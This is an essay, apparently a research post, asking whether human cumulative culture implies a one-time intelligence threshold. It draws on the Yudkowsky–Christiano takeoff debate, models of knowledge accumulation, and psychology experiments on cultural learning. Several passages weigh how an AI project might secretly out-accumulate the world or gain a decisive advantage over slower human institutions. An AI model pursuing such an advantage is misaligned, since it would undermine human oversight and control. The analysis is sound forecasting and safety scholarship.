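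The zero-to-one description fits awkwardly with Vinding's own account of history. He says that the two leaps between early humans and today's humans unfolded over thousands of years, and that the growth of understanding has accelerated in recent centuries. That acceleration suggests the process is still under way, and it is hard to say how much of it remains. But if Vinding is right that the process took place between brains and not inside them, the fact that it continues doesn't show that a better brain would start another one.

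Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, made a similar argument in a comment on a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Another participant had summarised Henrich's theory that culture and brains drove each other's growth. Barnett agreed with most of it, though he insisted that individual humans are smarter than individual chimpanzees. He wrote that a species can go a long time without cumulative culture and then "blow up" shortly after it acquires a little, but that accumulating culture slightly faster afterwards does not cause another explosion.

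Early humans built a culture of their own, separate from other animals. Barnett thinks an AI slightly better than people at accumulating culture would instead be another important input to the human economy and would speed up technology for everybody.

Barnett's argument depends on the AI being only slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge. A far better AI might have as little use for the human economy as humans have for chimpanzee society. Barnett therefore needs the slightly better AI to come first and to have time to change the economy before the far better one arrives. Christiano expects this, because he thinks that before anyone can train a very powerful AI, somebody else can train one that is a little worse.

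Yudkowsky answered Christiano that evolution also produced a slightly worse human first, *Homo erectus*. A commenter then guessed how Yudkowsky would quantify the gap. *Homo erectus* appeared about 2 million years ago, and life began about 3.77 billion years ago. Scaled to the 65 years that AI research had then existed, the gap between an AI able to build an *erectus*-level civilisation and one able to build a human-level civilisation would be about twelve days. Yudkowsky replied that he had briefly tried to remember where he had said this.

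The figure depends almost entirely on the starting point. Measured from the beginning of hominid evolution, which Yudkowsky elsewhere puts at about 5 million years ago, the same calculation gives 26 years. Nothing about AI research makes the origin of life the right starting point, so we can't use the estimate to judge whether the rest of the world would have days or decades to adapt.

The participant also had a better argument, that much of what slows people in accumulating knowledge is biological. People become less adaptable with age, need sleep, die, and must specialise because no life is long enough to learn everything. An AI would escape most of these limits, which is a reason to expect it to be much better than people at adding to what it knows.

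### One per cent over the threshold or ninety-nine

Yudkowsky had already considered the objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, in a chain of points and counterpoints. He first concedes that speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries. If no further inventions of this kind are possible, most of the great gain from human intelligence may already have happened.

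Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, because people can describe a skill to one another but can't pass it on whole. He imagines thousands of duplicate Einsteins who read one another's minds, as copies of an AI might. He suggests that, compared with them, humans could be 1% of the way over the threshold rather than 99%.

The next counterpoint is that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky supposes a constant population of 100 million whose success depends on the largest amount of thinking that anybody can draw together. He gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his example. Let *N* be the number of minds, and let each be able to build on a share *c* of what every other mind works out. The thinking behind any one mind's ideas is then

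*L* = 1 + *c*(*N* − 1),

measured in minds. With 100 million minds and no sharing, *L* is 1. At 1% sharing it is about a million, and at 99% it is about 99 million. The first percentage point multiplies the total by a million, and the next 98 together multiply it by only 99.

On these assumptions, each of a thousand minds that share 1% of their thinking has 11 times as much to draw on as each of 100 million that share nothing. If the thousand share everything, each can draw on 1,000 minds' worth of thinking, but each of 100 million that share 1% can draw on a thousand times as much. This illustrates Barnett's view that a small group of perfect accumulators can't outdo a large population of poor ones.

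Yudkowsky warns that the conclusion would be less clear for something like a pile of uranium, in which each atom that splits sets off others. If the average number it sets off, *k*, is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if *k* is above 1, it grows. Suppose each idea would prompt two more if everyone concerned heard of it, but only a share *c* of ideas get through, so *k* is 2*c*. The first percentage point of *c* is then worthless, because the reaction grows only when *c* is above 50%. Raising *c* further makes it grow faster. After ten rounds, a reaction has grown by a factor of about 2.6 if *k* is 1.1 (*c* is 55%) and 1,024 if *k* is 2 (*c* is 100%).

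His other counterpoint is to ask why the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed brought returns that seem well above those of writing or speech, if the ability to accumulate knowledge brought only one large gain. The press helps his case because it improved communication without changing anybody's brain, long after the supposed threshold. But it is weak evidence about the size of the gain, since about three centuries passed between the first European presses and the industrial revolution, and much else changed in that time. Printing shows that communication can bring another large gain. It also shows that the gain can spread among many users, since other people could copy the innovation.

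### A model of what survives

Yudkowsky's example concerns minds that share ideas with their contemporaries. A model of knowledge passing between generations gives a different pattern. Suppose that a share *r* of a society's knowledge survives each generation and that each of *N* people adds an amount *d* in a lifetime. If one generation has a stock *K*, the next has *rK* + *Nd*. The stock stops changing when additions equal losses, at

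*K* = *Nd* / (1 − *r*).

If nothing survives, each generation has only what it discovered itself, *Nd*. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.01 adds about 1% to this stock, while raising it from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the stock by 10. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 10 again, as does going from 0.99 to 0.999, so the large gains don't end after any single step.

Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) cites a similar result by Lewis and Laland. Raising each learner's chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of the chain of learners who pass it on, because it halves the failure rate, as in the stock model.

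Large gains from better retention still don't make a small group powerful. Suppose 1,000 excellent learners keep 99.9% of their knowledge from one generation to the next, 100 million ordinary ones keep 90%, and each person adds an amount *d* per generation. The small group's stock of knowledge settles at 1,000*d* × 1,000, or a million *d*. The large group's settles at 100 million *d* × 10, or a billion *d*, which is a thousand times more. The model assumes the stock is proportional to population, though extra people may add less than this if they repeat one another's discoveries, or more if they specialise.

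Better retention also increases knowledge slowly. A society that raises *r* from 0.9 to 0.99 will eventually have ten times as much knowledge, but the first half of that increase will take about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years. If a group forgot nothing, its knowledge would grow by *Nd* every generation without limit. But such a group of a thousand minds, starting from nothing, would need a million generations to accumulate a billion *d*.

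An AI that started with the human record and kept reading what people publish would be ahead of the world only by the knowledge it had added and kept secret. In the example, the 100 million people add a tenth to their stock of knowledge each generation, so a project would have to secretly add as much as they all add in a generation to be 10% ahead of them. It would need more minds, faster minds, or minds that discover more in the same time, since perfect memory would not help.

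The model leaves out how knowledge helps people make more knowledge. If each generation adds a fraction *g* of the stock it inherits, the next stock is (*r* + *g*)*K*. With *g* at 0.05, the stock shrinks by 5% a generation when *r* is 0.9 and grows by 4% when *r* is 0.99. The change from decline to growth is a true one-time threshold, because a society that was losing its knowledge begins to accumulate it without limit. Afterwards, better retention adds little, since even perfect retention would raise growth only from 4% to 5%. Doubling *g* instead, with *r* still at 0.99, would raise growth to 9%, and the model sets no upper limit on *g*.

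If human knowledge behaves like this, the threshold argument holds for keeping knowledge but not for creating it. Print and computers already preserve written knowledge almost perfectly, so a flawless memory would give a machine little advantage over people with libraries. A machine that was much better at making discoveries could gain a great deal. But a high *g* helps with problem-solving, which Barnett and Vinding think has mattered less in human history than social learning, and a rival project with a similar system would have a high *g* too.

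### Whether human minds can already think anything

A one-time threshold might also lie in what a mind can think about. Humans grasp concepts that chimpanzees can't represent, such as the number thirty-seven. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nobody in the story is superintelligent, however fast the computers are. This idea is obviously inspired by a standard result in the theory of computation, that a machine that can run one simple kind of universal program can run any program, given enough time and memory.

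Yudkowsky finds this argument much weaker than the one about communication. Many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated brain would understand linear algebra, but the person would not. So something can be able in principle to compute everything, as an immortal mouse would be, and still understand very little.

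He thinks the best case for a threshold here is that science may be nearly finished, in the sense that a human level of abstraction is enough for every useful technology that physics allows. He admits that people seem able to grasp all the future technologies they can now imagine. He calls this weak evidence, and there is reason to agree, because people could not imagine a technology that required concepts beyond human reach.

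Vinding uses chess to argue that there may be little room above the human range. He is arguing against a picture in which a village idiot scores 90 for intelligence, Einstein 100, and a future AI many hundreds more. Chess ratings predict the results of games, and a beginner might have a rating of 300. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best possible machine is estimated to reach about 3600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore more than three times the gap between the champion and the best possible machine. Computers took more than four decades, and a millionfold increase in computing power, to go from beating novices to beating Kasparov in 1997.

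These figures are evidence against the idea that all humans are bunched together at one point on the scale, but they don't show that the remaining gap is harmless. As Vinding notes, a difference of 700 points means that the weaker player scores about 1.5%, so the machine would win nearly every game. Ratings so far above the human range are also hard to interpret. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky wondered whether they still measured the same thing, and Christiano called them "extremely problematic". Perfect play is also a limit in chess, whereas nobody knows how far human engineering is from the best possible.

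Yudkowsky argues that every gain is a one-time gain in a trivial sense, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new inventions keep coming. He readily accepts that hominids crossed thresholds, but he is less willing to believe that so young a species is already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He also doubts very much that no large threshold lies ahead. He thinks plausible candidates include rewriting one's own source code and spreading onto new hardware, which people can't do, but he admits that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute claims about such thresholds. His argument leaves open the possibility of another large gain but doesn't show that only one system would get it.

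### Why evolution was slow to reach culture

Christiano offered a different reason not to expect a second jump, in a 2018 essay that Ngo quotes at length. Chimpanzees' survival depends little on making technology or passing on knowledge, so simple changes might have made them much better at culture without natural selection ever favouring those changes. Even in humans, selection acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, although the group gains enormously. When the right abilities finally came together, humans pulled ahead abruptly because the opportunity had gone unused for so long.

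Christiano argues that AI developers, unlike evolution, are always trying to make their systems more useful. They would probably adopt a useful change while systems were still weak, so progress would come in many small steps. He thinks the human jump was sudden because evolution had not been selecting for culture, and that developers who overlook nothing useful would leave no such jump to make. He still expects AI progress to become very fast, but he denies that it will leap ahead without warning.

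Ngo splits the argument into two questions. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that AI developers will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to their systems.

Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. He gives a 45% chance to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour these cultural skills. In support, he notes that language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, that speakers may lie, and that listeners may give nothing in return. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and animals have often overcome them by starting with their relatives. He is inclined towards Christiano's explanation because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees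 useful cultural skills.

He puts 40% on the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Lewis and Laland's result suggests how this might work, because the value of copying rises steeply as errors become rare. Culture might also be useful only in large groups. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without strong general abilities already in place. If either of these explanations is right, the suddenness came from the nature of the abilities, and an AI that acquired the last missing ability might also improve suddenly.

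On the second question, Ngo notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Developers also leave most of the design to an automatic training process they don't fully understand. They may train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over, as they did with GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. Such a process could miss an important ability for the same reasons evolution did.

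One reader calculated that Ngo's figures give Christiano's argument an 85% chance of failing, since the argument needs a yes to both questions and 0.5 × 0.3 is 0.15. This treats the two answers as independent. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind only slightly, because an objection to a reply to an argument by analogy leaves out most of what matters. Another reader thought Ngo had misplaced the emphasis, because AI developers differ from evolution in what they search for, not in how skillfully they search. In this reader's view, even a clumsy search for usefulness finds culture if culture is useful.

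Language models provide some evidence for each side. Their developers did find that learning from human writing is very useful, but they found it early enough to improve the method over many years. A commenter on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano noted that scores on a standard test of text prediction had risen steadily since at least 2014, with no obvious break when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrived in 2017. Christiano would predict this for a quantity people were trying to improve.

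Other abilities may improve less smoothly. Another commenter described early results from a large collection of language tasks, where scores rose slowly until models had about 10 billion adjustable numbers and then rose much faster. On some tasks, performance went from almost nothing to nearly human. A third pointed out that any score with a fixed maximum tends to rise fastest in the middle, and that contributors may have chosen tasks slightly too hard for existing models. The jumps could therefore be partly due to how the tasks were chosen and scored.

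Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one test of their views: whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano eventually gave this a chance of about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but this is only modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had thought the result only about twice as likely as Christiano did. The two rival companies also reached it within days of each other.

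## General intelligence, social adaptations or learned skills as the basis of culture

Ngo's estimates depended on whether chimpanzees lack particular cultural skills or the general abilities that would make those skills worth having. Psychologists and anthropologists who have studied this question have proposed three main answers. Some think people build up culture because they reason well about causes. Others think natural selection gave people special skills for learning from one another. A third group thinks children acquire even those skills from the people around them, much as they learn to read.

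### Reasoning as the source of know-how

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, thought it could not explain the human intellect. He thought foragers needed a brain only slightly better than a gorilla's but had one almost equal to a philosopher's. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that foragers need all the intelligence they have.

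The cognitive niche, a term Pinker took from John Tooby and Irven DeVore, is a way of living by cause-and-effect reasoning and cooperation. Except for fruit, nearly everything an animal eats comes from an organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Most animals can overcome these defences only by evolving. People can work out how to overcome them within a lifetime, for example by setting a trap or soaking a plant until it is safe to eat, while their prey can respond only over many generations.

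One of Pinker's examples is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an active burrow by the insects at its entrance and lit a smoky fire there. Smoke rising elsewhere showed them the other entrances, which they sealed. After several failed attempts to dig the animal out, one man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it, and the others dug where they heard the knot. Pinker thinks the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

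Culture enters the theory mainly through language. People who teach others to fish keep the skill, whereas they would lose a fish by giving it away. Speech therefore lets people do one another large favours while giving up little, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Pinker sees no need to give cultural evolution a primary role beyond what people ordinarily call history.

He also explains how an ability that evolved for hunting could extend to science. People apply their ideas of space and force to abstract subjects, as when they say that a meeting went from three o'clock to four. The logic carries over too, so just as a messenger who has gone from Paris to Istanbul is no longer in Paris, a book that Michael has given to Lisa is no longer Michael's. Pinker thinks anybody can learn science by stretching familiar ideas, but not easily. He writes that in most times and places people could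 handle only "one", "two" and "many" exactly, and had to estimate larger amounts.

Much of Pinker's evidence would fit other theories equally well. Men in foraging societies eat more than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32. Pinker infers that hunting depends on knowledge, but young hunters could gain that knowledge either by copying their elders or by working things out themselves. He also predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language and sociability will show signs of natural selection. Such signs would count against a purely cultural theory, but his main opponents also expect selection to have favoured bigger brains, because people needed them to store what they learned from others.

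### The objection that nobody is clever enough

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they don't think this explains why humans live in a wider range of habitats than any other land vertebrate. Intelligence varies by degrees, and chimpanzees can solve problems that monkeys can't, yet they haven't spread across the globe. In their view, humans differ sharply from other animals in their ability to learn from others.

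Franklin's lost expedition is one of their examples, but the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better one, because they remembered the tools they could no longer make. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fish spears, although fish were plentiful and their population was shrinking. They took these tools up again at once when migrants from Baffin Island arrived around 1862, and their population then grew.

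This is strong evidence that intelligent people in great need may fail to reinvent even a tool they remember. It is less clear how far the case generalises, since a small group has few potential inventors. Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) note in *Cultural evolution* that critics also dispute a better-known example of the same kind, Tasmania's shrinking toolkit.

Pinker's side can reply that social learning simply spreads the cost of each invention over everybody who uses it. Boyd and colleagues answer that cheap copying alone does a population no good. Suppose that the right technique is worth *b* and that working it out costs *c*. Individual learners then get *b* − *c*. Imitators pay nothing, but conditions change, so what they copy works only with probability *p*. While imitators are rare, they do better than learners, and natural selection makes them more common. They then increasingly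 copy one another, their information gets older, and *p* falls until

*pb* = *b* − *c*.

At this point everybody gets *b* − *c*, the same as if nobody had ever imitated. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, for example, imitators spread until what they copy works only 80% of the time, and the average stays at 8.

Imitation raises the average only if it also improves the stock of techniques. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. People can work things out when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can start from their teachers' results and add small improvements. They can also compare teachers and copy the most successful, which takes very little understanding. A hunter who copies the shape of the best local bow and the sinew plaiting of the best hunter in the next community may end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

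People would sometimes do worse by trusting their own judgement. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but cyanide at levels nobody can taste does serious harm over the years. A clever cook who tested each step by its effect on the flavour might well drop a step that kept her family healthy.

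Other cases fit both accounts. In 1824, the Greenlandic hunter Jens Reimer tried to make his kayak steady enough to shoot from by trailing a line behind it, and then by fastening a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of European ships' rudders. Neither worked well. Younger hunters made crude copies of the plate and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, where they happened to steady the kayak. Boyd and colleagues emphasise this accident and the fifty years of small improvements that followed. But Reimer had seen a problem and borrowed a solution from a different kind of boat, as Pinker's theory would predict.

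### Technical reasoning

A narrower theory holds that culture rests on reasoning about objects. Boyd and colleagues argued that nobody is smart enough to acquire all the information needed to survive in any single habitat. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, accept this but add that "all of us are smart enough to acquire each piece of information". They distinguish between the content of culture, which people get largely from others, and the mental structure that lets people absorb and improve it. An animal without this structure would gain nothing from living among excellent tools.

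Osiurak and Reynaud call the structure technical reasoning, the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who wants to slice a tomato knows, even if she can't put it into words, that the cutter must be harder, sharper and thinner than what it cuts. She chooses a knife and pictures its motion through the tomato before she moves her hand. She can later apply the same principle to a saw and a plank. They think people need this ability to copy a technique as well as to invent one, because a learner has to work out which parts of a demonstration matter.

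Their best evidence comes from patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Patients who struggle with familiar tools also tend to struggle with new ones, and studies that map the injuries repeatedly find damage to a small area called PF in the left parietal lobe. If this area stored only learned movements for familiar tools, damage to it should not affect the use of new ones. Brain scans of healthy people show activity there when they think about what a tool does to an object and when they watch someone else use one. *The cortical thickness of the area PF of the left inferior parietal* also links the thickness of this area to scores on tests of physical reasoning.

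These findings support the claim that people use the same ability to handle tools and to understand other people's tool use. They don't show that this ability sets humans apart, because all the patients and volunteers were human. Osiurak and Reynaud base that claim on other research. Chimpanzees choose heavier stones for tougher nuts, and New Caledonian crows make hooks, but only humans exploit the natural forces of wind, water and fire. Osiurak and Reynaud infer that only humans can reason about causes they can't see.

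People copy irrelevant features, such as the thickness of an uncle's bow when only the plaiting helps. Boyd and colleagues had offered this habit as evidence against a large role for causal understanding. Osiurak and Reynaud reply that this takes an "omniscient view" of technical reasoning, since people can reason about a bow and still be wrong about which features matter. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any failure of understanding is then compatible with it.

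Osiurak and Reynaud's theory supports Bostrom and Yudkowsky less than it first appears to. They say that technical reasoning is specific to the physical world and distinct from the abstract problem-solving that intelligence tests measure, which depends more on the front of the brain. On their account, someone could be outstanding at logical puzzles without being any better at the technical reasoning that produced human technology.

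### Social skills that evolved

The psychologist Michael Tomasello attributes the difference between humans and other apes to social abilities. Human infants follow another person's gaze, point things out just to share them, and treat an activity as something two people do together. He calls the underlying ability shared intentionality. A child who understands what a demonstrator is trying to do can copy the method as well as the result, and accurate copying preserves a technique until somebody improves it. Tomasello compares this to a ratchet, which turns forward but doesn't slip back.

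In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues published the best-known test of this idea, a set of tasks given to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who had not started school. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities or choosing a working tool. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a pointing finger or working out what somebody intended. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each got about 68% right and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children got about 74% right, while both kinds of ape got about a third.

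If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which develop early and let children learn what their group knows. On this view, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, adults are better at physical problems largely because of what they have learned from others.

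Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that humans had run all the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could explain part of the gap on the social tasks, since an ape may be less interested in a person's gaze than in another ape's.

The children may also have only equalled the chimpanzees on the physical tasks because general reasoning matures later than social skill. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* notes that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The children were two and a half and had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults reason far better than chimpanzees about tools and causes. Tomasello would attribute this to years of learning from other people, but it could also be due to later maturation, and a single test at two and a half can't distinguish the two explanations.

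Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and found results largely comparable with those of the apes. Ravens also did about as well as great apes, as the title of the raven study indicates. These results could mean, as Tomasello believes, that only humans have moved ahead of the other species, and that they did so in social skill. But tasks that hardly separate a baboon from a chimpanzee may be too coarse to show that a toddler and a chimpanzee reason equally well.

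Social skill may depend on general intelligence. *Reading wild minds* estimated how well seven species of non-human primate anticipate an opponent, based on their choices in simple competitive games against humans. Species with larger brains did better, but species that live in larger groups did not. It also found a gap between great apes and humans. If anticipating others improves with brain size, an increase in general intelligence could have produced some of the human social advantage that Tomasello considers special.

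Group life does not always favour bigger brains. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* that companions add uncertainty about their own behaviour but remove uncertainty about the rest of the world, for example by finding food. Living in a group can therefore reduce an animal's need to think for itself.

It is also unclear how much of human social behavior is unique. *The origins of human cumulative culture* observes that other species show most of the supposedly unique traits, including teaching, to a lesser degree. It proposes that human ancestors came to depend so heavily on learning from one another that selection strengthened these abilities. The abilities would then be both a cause and a consequence of culture, so it matters whether brains or culture grew first.

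### Social skills that children learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that skills such as imitation and teaching distinguish humans, but in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she denies that children inherit them genetically. She compares them to reading, which literate adults do automatically and with specialised brain regions, although writing is too recent for genes to have evolved for it. Children build the skill from older abilities, such as seeing and speaking, with help from people who can already read. Heyes thinks they build imitation, mind-reading (working out what others think and want) and probably language in much the same way.

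According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, children do inherit what Heyes calls a starter kit, which includes greater tolerance of other people, more attention to them, and stronger general abilities to form associations and control their own behaviour. The kit helps children learn everything from foraging to language. Teaching, for instance, requires noticing where a beginner's performance differs from an expert's, and the paper argues that people learn to do this in childhood by watching and interacting with more experienced teachers.

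Imitation is the hardest case for Heyes, because a baby can't see its own face and so has no obvious way to know which movement matches a smile. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review that discusses her book, describes her answer, which she calls associative sequence learning. The baby comes to link the sight of an action with the feeling of doing it because the two often occur together, as when it watches its own hands, looks in a mirror or smiles at an adult who smiles back.

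Two findings support this. When adults watch somebody move a finger, the muscles of their own matching finger respond slightly. Caroline Catmur, Heyes and a colleague reversed this response by training adults to move the index finger whenever they saw a little finger move, and vice versa, so experience can change the link between seeing and doing. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues then tested 106 infants four times in their first nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of eleven demonstrations. Andrew Meltzoff, who first reported imitation by newborns, and his colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the infants did copy an adult putting out her tongue. Even if they are right, one gesture is a small part of what a child can eventually imitate.

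Her evidence on mind-reading is weaker. She relies partly on a study of more than 1,000 pairs of twins, which found that differences in how well five-year-olds understood others' beliefs came mostly from their environments. But this finding about why some children do better than others doesn't explain why nearly all children acquire the skill, just as accidents explain most differences in how many legs people have but not why people have two.

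Pierre Jacob and Thom Scott-Phillips raised a further difficulty in *Is Mindreading a Gadget?* (2021). To learn from conversation about beliefs, a child has to understand that the speaker is trying to tell her something, which already requires some mind-reading. In some experiments, infants too young for such conversation look longer when a person acts in a way that doesn't fit what that person should believe. Heyes thinks simpler reactions to novelty explain these results, and other researchers have failed to replicate several of them.

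Studies of other animals support the idea that learning from others may not need a special mechanism. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, describe experiments in which bumblebees learned to visit flowers where other bees were feeding. The bees had apparently learned to associate other bees with food, as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a sound with food. Bees that had found bitter liquid near other bees learned to avoid them.

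But chimpanzees also learn by association, and Boyd and colleagues note that attempts to raise them as humans have failed. Heyes therefore needs the inherited starter kit to explain why children who grow up among people acquire these skills and chimpanzees raised the same way acquire almost none. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a related approach in which small changes to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention were enough to start the process. The more of these changes such theories need, the closer they come to Tomasello's claim that evolution made humans social learners.

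### Where the theories contradict one another

Pinker has to deny that most useful techniques improved without anybody understanding why they worked. Boyd and colleagues need only one such technique that came from copying successful people to show that this happens, but they need a great many to show that it explains most of human success. Osiurak and Reynaud have to deny that teaching and imitation are essential, and they cite experiments in which people who saw only the previous participant's finished product still improved on it. These experiments matter to all three theories, though the participants were adults who had already spent a lifetime learning from other people.

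Moll, Nichols and Pueschel (2020) similarly object, in *Shared intentionality shapes humans' technical know-how*, that if children develop their understanding of tools by taking part in activities with adults, technical reasoning isn't a separate, non-social ability from which culture later grew. According to *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming*, this view holds that social abilities transform the abilities humans share with other apes, including causal understanding. To answer the objection, Osiurak and Reynaud would have to show that technical reasoning develops much the same way without such activities, but nobody can ethically raise children without them.

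Tomasello's account predicts that children develop the main social skills early and dependably, without much training, while Heyes's predicts that these skills vary with a child's experience. Clear evidence of rich imitation in newborns would count heavily against Heyes. Finding a society whose adults had normal intelligence but hardly understood one another's beliefs, because nobody had taught them to, would count as heavily against Tomasello.

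Several of these abilities may have been necessary. According to *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, most of the research that supports evolved skills for culture shows how people behave and doesn't directly test whether their minds evolved for it. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage* argues that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and that trial and error works best when a society provides structure for it, as in an apprenticeship. Singh and colleagues cite theoretical work in which producing new techniques matters as much for cumulative culture as preserving old ones. Among their bees, for example, the trick of pulling a string to get food spread from a trained bee to most of its colony's foragers, but almost no bee could discover it alone.

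### What each theory implies for a superhuman mind

Of the three kinds of theory, Pinker's most supports the claim that more intelligence brings more culture. If know-how comes from causal reasoning, a better reasoner should produce more of it. His arms race also suggests how one mind might get ahead. People overpower their prey because they devise new methods within a lifetime, while the prey's defences take generations to change. An AI that devised methods in hours might have a similar advantage over institutions that need years to respond. But people, unlike prey, can work out a defence and tell others about it, and AIs could help them.

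Technical reasoning would support the claim only if the AI had that ability. A system trained mostly on text might know a great deal about tools without being able to judge whether a new one will work. Practice with robots or realistic simulations might teach it to judge this, but higher scores on mathematical problems would not alone show that it had learned to do so.

If Tomasello is right, a mind could excel at solving problems and still contribute little to culture, as Vinding's account also implies. Such a mind would lack the ability to share goals and attention. By contrast, the toddlers in Herrmann's study were no better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning but much better at learning from people. Engineers could try to build these social abilities into an AI, but nothing in Tomasello's theory suggests that a more intelligent AI would acquire them automatically.

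In Heyes's theory, a learner can acquire the capacity for culture from culture itself. A machine with general learning ability might therefore learn to imitate and teach as children do, if it were exposed to enough human behaviour. This would make the capacity easier for an AI to gain and harder for one project to monopolise. More intelligence might still help, because the starter kit in Heyes's theory includes stronger general learning, but most of the capacity would come from the learner's teachers.

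A fourth possibility is that a sufficiently able mind would have little use for learning from its peers. In *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, learning from others takes hold reliably only among agents of middling ability. Less able agents give cues too unreliable to be worth copying, and very able ones can manage alone. Humans seem to be an exception, since they are highly intelligent yet depend heavily on one another. But ability in this account is relative to the demands of the environment. An AI that tried to overtake the rest of the world would face far greater demands than any forager, so it might need to learn from others however capable it was.

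## Experiments on how technology accumulates, with and without understanding

The cultural objection claims that a group can become more powerful without its members becoming cleverer, which could happen if tools get better while nobody's understanding improves. But if people can improve their tools only as far as they understand them, a group's power depends on how well its members think. Psychologists have tested whether tools can improve without better understanding by passing a task down a line of people who never meet, each starting where the last one stopped.

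### A wheel on a track

In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave French students a wheel with four spokes, each carrying a weight that could be set in any of 12 positions. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll a metre down a sloping track as fast as possible. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Everyone after the first student in each chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced, and students earned more if the next person in the chain also did well.

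A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to spin, but moving the top and downhill weights outwards gives it a better start. The best wheel is a compromise between the two. The weights can be set in 20,736 (12⁴) ways, and a whole chain could try only 25 of them.

On their last attempts, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains had closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the maximum. Each student then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students got 4.60 right on average and the fifth students got 4.47.

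In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for the next person. Speeds rose at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only 6 got one that covered both principles, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. Students who read that the weights belonged near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how an unbalanced one performed. They understood that principle better than students without a theory did, but understood the other principle worse.

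From the beginning, however, the students favoured wheels whose centre of mass lay at the axle or on the side that helps the wheel start, and Derex and colleagues thought this had certainly sped up the improvement. The experiment is evidence that a tool can improve while people's understanding of it stays the same, which is a weaker claim than that it can improve without any understanding.

### Whether understanding stood still

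François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that technical reasoning is the basis of culture, and they were writing an article defending this theory when the wheel results appeared. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recounts how his group came to suspect that the test was flawed. Students could either name a wheel or answer "no difference", which was always wrong. If they assumed that each of the three answers was right about equally often, they would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time and been wrong each time.

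Somebody who did that could not score more than six or seven out of ten, however well she understood wheels. The students' averages were also below five, the score expected from guessing between the two wheels. A test with these faults could easily have missed a small gain in understanding.

Osiurak's group in Lyon built a copy of the wheel and wrote 24-question tests without a "no difference" option. They added a control group that never worked with the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

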